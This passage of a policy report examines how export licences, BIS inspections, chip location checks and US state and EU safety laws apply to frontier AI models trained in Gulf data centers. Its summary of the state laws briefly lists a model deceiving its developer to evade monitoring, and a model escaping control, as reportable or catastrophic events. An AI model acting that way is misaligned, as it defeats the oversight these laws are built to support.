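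The Export Control Reform Act limits judicial review, so companies have few ways to challenge the rule directly. A company that BIS accused of a breach could presumably still argue that the Act does not cover computing services. Companies can send objections to BIS until 19 January 2027, although the rule is already in force. Morrison Foerster suggests they comment on the 12 million TPP threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites.

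## Whether the conditions are checked and obeyed

Enforcing any condition on a chip abroad depends on somebody finding out when a company breaks it. BIS can inspect an operator's records, send an officer to the data center or work with the local police, but it has few people outside the United States. Most public evidence about the results comes from BIS's yearly totals and from criminal cases, which concern missing goods much more than how an operator runs its data center.

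### How many inspections BIS can make

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its inspections of foreign buyers end-use checks. According to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. Only 54 took place before shipment. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, which check what happened to goods after delivery. Export control officers, whom BIS stations at US embassies and consulates, carried out about 88% of the checks.

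A very small staff made these roughly 1,620 checks. Axios (2025) reported in June that BIS had 12 of these officers and wanted 30. If those 12 officers did all the checks, each made about 135 in the year, or slightly more than one every two working days. At that pace, an officer could confirm that a buyer exists and has the goods, but would struggle to go through a cloud company's customer records.

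The totals cover every kind of controlled item, so the number of checks on AI chips can't be worked out from them. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025, so it made about six checks for every 100 applications. This ratio is only a rough guide to coverage, because an officer may check goods that BIS licensed in an earlier year or that needed no licence.

Large data centers should be easier to inspect than these figures suggest, because they hold many chips in one place. BIS approved up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Humain in November 2025. At 72 chips to a rack, G42's full allotment would fill about 490 racks, which one inspector could count in a day. Visiting every large site in the Gulf four times a year would take a small part of BIS's current effort. BIS could therefore realistically count the chips there, if the UAE and Saudi Arabia let the inspectors in.

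South-East Asia is harder to check because the chips pass through many more companies. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* counted export control officers in only nine places abroad, with a single officer responsible for South-East Asia and Australia. BIS may have added staff there since, but in November 2026 it added a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which will give whoever covers the region much more to check.

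The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether BIS made post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong on time and held violators to account. According to *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026), the auditors found that BIS did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up. The audit doesn't show that checks in the UAE are equally inconsistent, because the Chinese government can obstruct visits and a friendly government probably wouldn't. But BIS worries most about China, so weak checking there is a bad sign for its checks elsewhere.

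BIS has grown, but mostly to do work other than overseeing AI data centers. According to GAO, Congress's auditor, the bureau had 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 585 in 2024. About 60% of the increase in its funding came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent it mainly on export controls against Russia and on a new office for the security of information technology supply chains.

In July 2026 Kessler asked Congress to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. He said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The inspection figures support his claim, though an agency head asking for money has a reason to stress a shortage. Mondaq reports that the request included 40 more export control officers abroad and 38 specialised engineers. The officers could visit many more data centers. The engineers would decide whether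 goods need a licence and give technical testimony, so they would add little to BIS's ability to judge an AI model.

### Penalties and prosecutions

BIS counts about $324 million in civil and criminal penalties for 2025, compared with $16 million in 2024. A few large cases explain much of the increase. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay $95 million in a year when BIS's civil penalties totalled $108 million. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for exporting chipmaking machines to a blacklisted company. These cases show that BIS will punish large American companies, which should deter Microsoft or Oracle from ignoring a licence condition. But both cases concerned tools for designing and making chips, not how anyone used a data center.

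AI chips have been diverted to China. TechRadar's *DoJ takes down sophisticated network smuggling $160m worth of AI chips* (2025) reports that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, confessed to using his company to smuggle H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. At about $30,000 a chip, that would be around 5,300 chips, with seven times the computing power at which section 744.24 applies. The Department of Justice said Hsu was on bond awaiting sentencing and two other men were in custody awaiting further proceedings.

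Other cases were still allegations when prosecutors announced them:

- The Department of Justice accused four people in Florida of exporting Nvidia chips to China between September 2023 and November 2025.
- In March 2026 the Department of Justice announced charges against three people over servers made by Super Micro, an American computer company. One of the three was a co-founder of the company. The indictment puts the value of the servers at $2.5 billion, and BIS calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.
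- Prosecutors charged three more people that month with conspiring to smuggle chips worth millions of dollars, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ charges two US citizens with conspiring to smuggle AI technology* (2026).
- A Californian arrested in late 2026 faces up to 20 years in prison over more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

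In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Smugglers therefore run a real risk of prosecution, but the charges don't show what share of them get away with it. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Nvidia said the diversion that authorities and the press had found was insignificant, a drop in the ocean compared with the computing power China already has. That may be true proportionally, but if the prosecutors are right, the Super Micro servers alone could have filled a large data center.

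### The Megaspeed investigation

The best public example of a BIS inspection at a company that runs AI data centers involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* summarises the Commerce and Justice Departments' account. In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation into suspected diversion, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records. Commerce agents visited Megaspeed with the Singaporean authorities in June 2025. Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

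Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that the statement did not announce any charges. Megaspeed says it complies with export control law.

Even so, the process was slow. Investigators did not visit until the following year, and the government took another 17 months to describe the case in public. Tom's Hardware also cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips for eight months after Nvidia put the parent on its no-sell list. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. If both accounts are accurate, neither the inspection nor the criminal investigation stopped the deliveries.

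### Smuggling and breaches of licence conditions

The prosecutions described above concern chips that allegedly went to China without permission, or that someone tried to send there. Neither these cases nor the Cadence and Applied Materials settlements accuse a data center operator of keeping its chips in the right place but breaking a condition on security, staff or customers.

Operators may be breaching their conditions without the public knowing. Smuggling leaves evidence that an investigator can find from outside, such as customs declarations, payments and empty racks, but if an operator in Abu Dhabi skipped its customer checks, the evidence would mostly be in its own files. BIS might also deal with a breach without announcing it. It sent 455 warning letters in fiscal year 2025, and since licences are confidential, a letter about a licence condition might never become public.

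A case in the Gulf has also had little time to develop. The UAE's ambassador to Washington announced in May 2026 that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, according to Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026). The rule that probably released G42 from its licence conditions took effect two months later. Conditions applied to Microsoft's earlier chips for longer, but outsiders have only Microsoft's word that it met them.

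Elsewhere, Chinese companies may have been using foreign data centers openly. In a letter of 15 November 2026, reported by MeriTalk, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press accounts that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. Officials wanted to prevent this kind of use in the Gulf. Whether it broke any rule depends partly on whether BIS's 2023 controls already covered data centers used mainly by Chinese companies, which BIS claims but others dispute.

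### How a chip can prove where it is

Location verification would let a supplier or BIS check on the chips continuously, whereas an inspector visits a data center for a day or two. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, explains a common proposal. It works like the ping test that BIS suggested to data center operators in January 2025, with a trusted "landmark" server timing the reply, but the chip also sends a cryptographic proof of its identity.

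The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, because cables rarely run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay. Using several servers in different cities can narrow the area, but not to a specific address.

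That is precise enough for most purposes. Singapore is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Hainan, China's southern island province, so a chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 15 milliseconds cannot be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. In Abu Dhabi, the method would work well against diversion to China but less well against diversion to Iran, whose coast is under 250 kilometres away. Ruling out Iran would require a reply within about two milliseconds.

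A fast reply is much better evidence than a slow one, because a busy network or a poor route can easily delay a signal, but no signal can travel faster than light. If a chip replies slowly or stops replying, BIS's handful of officers still have to find out why. The method also relies on the chip's identity key staying secret.

Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is renting a chip, what they are training on it or whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

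### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require checks of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version did not force companies to build in tracking or a remote off switch, and it accepted some security practices they already used. The Commerce Secretary would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user. Reports of new end users could be more useful for overseeing data centers than the chips' location, if "end user" includes customers who only rent time on the chips.

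The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Infobae reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

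Under the bill, according to Infobae, a company could rely on inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found in September 2026 that signals were the cheapest of these. Sworn statements would add the least, because BIS already depends heavily on what companies tell it.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It was close to becoming law in early December 2026. In November, the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, but that the administration had not endorsed it. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported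 that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to put it in the final version. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

The Act would not let anyone switch off a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 under which each advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Threatening to revoke an export licence gives BIS little leverage once the chips are in the data center, whereas a licence to operate would give the government power over a working data center. But the licensing system would be an obvious target for hackers, and host governments might not want to depend on chips that Washington could disable.

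### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has begun to require some customers to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which it introduced in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), a program on each server collects data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the software can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia's system estimates location from chip data and network delays. Nvidia has confirmed only that it can identify the country a chip is in.

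At first customers could choose whether to use the software. In early November 2026 Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in South-East Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, who get preferred access to chips. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software at all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. It also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

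TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 chips at that point. A single 200-megawatt site could hold about that many, based on Lennart Heim's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to a customer that refuses. The requirement seems to cover companies like Core42, G42's cloud business, but apparently not Oracle and Microsoft, which are American.

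Nvidia's requirement could work faster than a regulation, because a neocloud that wants the next generation of chips can't easily refuse it. The weakness is that Nvidia earns more when it sells more chips. Nvidia announced the requirement the day before Congress began questioning its executives about diversion, and could drop it later unless the Chip Security Act or a BIS rule makes something similar compulsory.

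The data might hint at a large training run, which typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. But a popular chatbot can also keep thousands of chips busy, and heavy use would not show who the customer is. Fleet Intelligence is meant to show BIS where chips are, and Nvidia has not offered it as a way to monitor training.

### What stands at the Abu Dhabi campus

The campus that prompted much of the Gulf licensing was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. In August an executive of Khazna Data Centers, which is building it, said the company had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). He expected to hand over capacity to customers before the end of the year. In late October The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest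 test yet* (2026) reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due in 2026, but that it was unclear how far the work had got. Everything after the first 1-gigawatt phase was still only planned.

The later phases may be quite different from the plan the two presidents unveiled. Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising the plan because of the war with Iran, in which attacks had damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the country. Four of Reuters' sources said a network of sites around the UAE would probably replace the single 5-gigawatt campus. Some of the new sites may be underground, according to the Straits Times' version of the report, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

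If the campus were split up, the smaller sites would be better suited to running finished models, because large training runs work best when the chips are close together, as The National notes. Inspectors would also have more places to visit. If the operators network the sites to work as one system, BIS would count their combined computing power when applying its limit for Chinese companies.

OpenAI and Oracle are to operate the first phase of the campus, Stargate UAE, and its backers talk mostly about serving users. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said Stargate UAE could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the most advanced models. The UAE's ambassador said the campus could serve about half the world's population. No large training run could have taken place in the new buildings while Khazna was still fitting them out, though this does not rule out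 training on chips elsewhere in the country.

The tenants of the first buildings will be able to train an advanced model there. If the buildings hold about 100,000 chips, each equal to between 3.3 and 5 H100s, the chips could perform 10^26 operations in six to nine days at 40% of peak speed. OpenAI and Oracle can bring in those chips without a licence, so the tenants could switch from serving models to training them without asking BIS, as long as the training was not for a Chinese company.

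BIS would also struggle to work out what share of American companies' computing power is now abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made approved companies report their total computing power by location twice a year. The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 cover only new shipments to Brazil and four South-East Asian countries. They leave out chips already installed, chips in Norway or the UAE, and the companies' chips in the United States.

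## What safety law asks of a model trained abroad

US export law allows an American developer on the approved-entity list to train any model in Abu Dhabi without telling BIS what the model can do. Safety laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union do require information about the model. They apply to the company that trains the model or puts it on the market, wherever the chips are, but differ in how close a connection to their own territory they require.

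### Whom the state laws bind

The three American laws share most of their wording. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained one, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

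These laws don't bind the owner of the chips. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts, licenses or uses other people's models is not a frontier developer in New York. G42 would therefore have no duties in New York for a model that an American tenant trained on its machines. Export licensing, by contrast, binds the operator directly but often binds the tenant only through a contract.

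SB 53 contains no territorial wording, so its text covers developers whether or not they train their models in California, sell them there or have an office there. But the state's Attorney General still has to sue in a court with jurisdiction over the company, and courts generally presume that a state's laws do not cover conduct entirely outside the state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so there is little doubt that the law reaches them.

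New York's RAISE Act is narrower. As written in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, it applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model being trained in Abu Dhabi is outside the law until its developer offers it to New Yorkers, unless some of the development happens in New York. If engineers in Manhattan designed and monitored the training run, the state could argue that they were developing the model there.

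MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the law from a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, which restricts how far states can burden trade beyond their borders. California's law has no such protection, but *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) would be an obstacle to a challenge. In that case the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pigs came from other states. By the same reasoning, a state can probably demand a safety report on a model that a company trained in the UAE and sells in that state, though courts look more closely at state laws that affect foreign trade.

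In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which would include every major developer in the world. That seems right for a model on sale, but is less clear for one that a foreign developer trains abroad and does not release.

### What the developer has to do

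A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

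Under California's SB 53, developers set their own thresholds. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore publish a weak framework and comply with it. But if a developer promises to run a certain test before release, California can fine it for skipping the test.

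Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, they must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

The laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. BIS never asked approved data centers to report anything like this. But the state laws are weak on theft,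 because stealing a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a spy copied an unreleased model in Abu Dhabi, the developer might not have to tell any of the three states until somebody was hurt.

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for handling these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. This could matter a great deal for training abroad, because an engineer supervising a run in Abu Dhabi from San Francisco would know things about the model that neither BIS nor a state official could learn by visiting the data center.

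### Registration in New York and audits in Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then on, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, according to the Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026). It must also pay its share of the state's oversight costs. The requirement looks a little like a licence, but the company has to disclose only its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, not which models it is training or where.

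The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) added the strongest check by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor must have access to the unredacted documents. The auditor decides whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements, including following its own framework, but does not have to test the model. The developer then publishes the report, with redactions, and sends a copy to the state.

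The Illinois law requires an audit starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires such an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the duty to have a framework also starts in 2028. The rest of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The fines are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clauses in California and New York also cover only large developers, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could train an enormous model, ignore its reporting duties and not face these fines. California's law, SB 53, gives the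 state no power to stop a training run.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, whether or not they are based in the EU. A developer that trains a model in Abu Dhabi and sells it in Paris has the same duties as one that trains in France. A developer based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

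The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce systemic risks and test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also report serious incidents and secure both the model and its "physical infrastructure". The security duty could cover a data center in Abu Dhabi, since the provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity wherever it keeps the model.

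The EU also requires notice earlier than the American states do. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power well in advance, so one planning a very large run for the EU market will usually know before training starts that it will meet the threshold. The Commission cannot refuse permission to train, but it can demand documents, evaluate the model, and order the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

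### What Washington used to ask

The federal government briefly collected information on large training runs. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act to require reports from companies that were training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected it and the model weights, and the results of their safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and computing power of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s.

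In September 2024 BIS proposed turning this into a quarterly report that would also cover plans for the next six months. The proposal applied to US companies, including their foreign branches, so an American company would apparently have had to report a training run in Abu Dhabi. This was the closest the US government came to a general duty to disclose training abroad, and BIS was also the agency that licensed the chips. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in January 2025, and BIS never finalised the rule.

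Nothing binding has replaced it. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that six large technology companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it would apply above 10^26 operations and require large developers to publish a framework and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire outside assessors licensed by the Commerce Department. The department, which already licenses chips, would then oversee model safety too, although through a different under secretary. The bill's title refers to AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", which suggests that it is meant to cover at least some activity abroad.

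Congress could also override the state laws. An earlier House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan released an outline of a new version that would keep stricter state laws in force. She may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

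The Trump administration has tried to weaken state laws in other ways. It set up a task force to challenge them in court, and the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that some of them conflict with federal law. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes. The White House has had more success with lobbying. In February 2026 it told Utah's senators that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill died in their chamber, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On 2 December, Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) still described the country as lacking comprehensive federal legislation.

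### A training run in Abu Dhabi

Suppose that a large Californian developer trains a model with 10^27 operations in Abu Dhabi and sells it across the United States. It has 100,000 new Nvidia chips there, about as many as the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could hold. If each is worth 3.3 H100s and runs at 40% of peak speed, training would take:

10^27 ÷ (330,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 7.7 million seconds, or about 89 days

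If each chip is equivalent to five H100s, the run would take about 58 days. A run that began in mid-December 2026 would therefore finish between mid-February and mid-March 2027, and the New York and Illinois laws would take effect partway through.

| | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export control, developer on the approved-entity list | No licence for the chips; the supplier asks whom the site serves | No duties about the model | No licence to use or sell the model in the United States |
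| Export control, developer not on the list | Licence for its own chips | Whatever conditions the licence contains | Conditions on the chips continue |
| California | Published framework already in force | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days | Transparency report by the time of release |
| New York | Nothing until 1 January 2027 | From January, the same kinds of duties if part of the work is in New York; incident reports within 72 hours | Disclosure statement, framework and transparency report to sell in New York |
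| Illinois | Nothing until 1 January 2027 | From January, incident reports within 72 hours | Transparency report by the time of release; framework and audit from 2028 |

The developer never needs anyone's approval for the training itself, and if it is on BIS's list, it doesn't need approval for the chips either. California can hold the company to its framework from the first day, but the framework only has to include a risk review before the company releases the model or uses it extensively internally. A developer could finish the whole training run before doing that review, unless it has promised to test earlier.

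The public would first learn about the model's risks from the transparency report, perhaps months after training ended. State officials might learn of them sooner through an incident report or a quarterly summary, but BIS might never hear about the model at all.

If the developer also planned to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission around the time training began, because the run would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations within the first day.

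If the developer keeps the model for its own staff, the export rules stay the same, but the developer no longer has to publish a transparency report, because all three states require one only when a model is made available to a third party. California would still require the framework, the confidential summaries and the incident reports. New York could require the same if staff developed or used the model there. In the EU, the Act's recitals exclude a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This gap is serious because a company could use such a model to write software or do AI research for months before selling anything.

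If the developer's Emirati subsidiary trains the model, the subsidiary is still a large frontier developer, because its affiliates' revenue counts along with its own. The parent may also be a large frontier developer if it initiated the training or has trained other frontier models. But the state laws do not clearly require the parent's framework to cover a subsidiary's model, and California would have trouble suing a subsidiary that does no business in the state. Export law covers subsidiaries more clearly, since BIS's list expressly includes those of the eight American companies.

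The position changes more if the developer is foreign-owned. If G42 trained the model for customers in the Gulf and never offered it in the United States, New York's law would not apply, and the other two states would struggle to enforce theirs. BIS could still withhold chips from G42, at least after the company's licence-free access ends in April 2027. The chip supply may be the only part of such a project that any American authority can influence.

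Moving the training run to Norway removes the need for a chip licence, even for a developer that isn't on the UAE list, but the supplier still needs information about the site's customers. The American safety laws apply unchanged. Norway is outside the EU but in the wider European Economic Area. Even if it adopts the AI Act, training a model there would not in itself place the model on the market.

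### The instruments compared

The table covers the main instruments as of early December 2026 and includes the New York and Illinois duties that begin later. Section 744.24 is BIS's new control on renting chips to Chinese companies and others based in embargoed countries.

| | Chip licence for the UAE | Section 744.24 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
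| Who is bound | Exporter and others the licence names | Supplier and data center operator | Developer | Developer | Developer | Company placing the model on the EU market |
| Trigger | Chips for a party not on the list | Over 12 million TPP for covered companies | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations and a link to New York | Over 10^26 operations | General-purpose model; more duties above 10^25 operations |
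| Content | Security, customers and reporting, as far as is known | Who the customers are | Risk framework, release reports, incidents | Same, plus registration | Same as California, plus yearly audit | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, security, incidents |
| Prior approval | Yes, for chips | Yes, for supply above the limit | No | No | No | No, but early notice |
| Checking | BIS inspections | Supplier's questions, BIS investigations | State reviews reports; Attorney General can sue | New state office; Attorney General can sue | Outside auditor; Attorney General can sue | Commission can demand documents and test the model |
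| Highest fine | Civil: $300,000 or twice the transaction, if greater | Same | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Publicity | Secret | Rule public, licences secret | Frameworks and release reports public | Same | Same, plus redacted audit | Summary of training data public, most other papers confidential |
| How a government can drop it | BIS changes the licence or the list | BIS rewrites the rule | New state law or federal preemption | Same | Same | New EU law |

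### Permission before training

One clear advantage of licensing is that BIS can refuse chips before a company has built anything, whereas a state can fine a developer only after the developer has broken a rule. No safety law gives an American state comparable power over a developer's supplies.

The possible fines for breaking a licence are also much larger than California's, which have a maximum of $1 million. Even at $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would cost $3 billion, and the maximum civil fine for a violation involving the whole purchase would be twice that, or $6 billion. A company would therefore risk far more by breaking a testing requirement in a BIS licence than by breaking the same requirement in its own Californian framework.

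But BIS approves the hardware, usually before the developer has designed the model. A data center can host many training runs over the life of its chips, and BIS has no general right to approve each one. The condition on training in the January 2025 rule came closer to giving it that right, but BIS never enforced the condition. The advantage of requiring approval in advance therefore applies to building the data center and serving certain customers, and hardly at all to training an American company's own model.

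The threat to withhold chips has a similar limit. BIS can punish a company for breaking a duty, but the published duties concern diversion, theft and Chinese customers. A developer that didn't test whether its model could help someone make biological weapons would break none of them. BIS could still refuse a later licence, but a threat that vague probably does little to change how a company trains its models.

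### Secret terms and public promises

Licence terms are easy to weaken when they are secret. In July 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for the largest operators in the UAE. Congress did not vote on the change, and nobody outside the government and the companies could read the conditions that had probably lapsed.

Legislators can weaken safety laws too. New York passed its original RAISE Act in 2025 and replaced it the following year, before it took effect. MultiState notes that the final version no longer covered "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. But both versions were public, so anyone could compare them. Employees, journalists and rivals can likewise compare the promises in a developer's published framework with what the developer did. This scrutiny partly makes up for California's lack of inspectors, though it works poorly for a model that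 outsiders have never used.

Licensing also does not cover most of the companies that matter, because the eight American firms on the approved-entity list can export chips to the UAE without a licence. Anthropic still needs one for its own chips, although it is subject to the same Californian safety law as OpenAI, Google and Meta.

The safety laws have their own critics. Roll Call reported that a safety group thought the House draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told the panel covered by Keith that differing state requirements would burden companies operating nationwide. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, wants states to keep most of their powers but thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A model trained in the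 UAE and sold in all 50 states could pose such a risk.

### Proposals to put safety duties into licences

Several researchers have suggested using control of chips to enforce safety standards. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI proposed that the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced developers, share the benefits of AI with other countries, and use their control of the chip supply to stop outsiders from undercutting those rules. Countries that wanted chips would then have a reason to adopt safety laws. This would suit the Gulf, where the UAE has already made promises about security and investment to get chips.

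In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made the narrower proposal that companies renting out computing power should identify customers training at the largest scale, keep records and alert the government to training runs that might be dangerous. BIS's January 2024 proposal for American cloud companies was similar. This approach suits data centers abroad because the operator can see how much computing power a tenant is using even if it knows nothing about the model.

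BIS could borrow much of the content from existing safety law. A licence for 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi could require anyone using them to train a model above 10^26 operations to do the following:

- notify BIS before the run starts
- follow a published safety framework
- have an outside evaluator test the model before wide use
- report critical incidents, and any theft of weights, within 72 hours

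BIS has already required outside testing of the hardware in some chip sales to China. Testing a model is harder, and BIS would need help from experts elsewhere in government. It would also have to show that the conditions served national security or foreign policy, the purposes for which Congress let it control exports. A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons would easily qualify, but a test for bias in hiring probably wouldn't.

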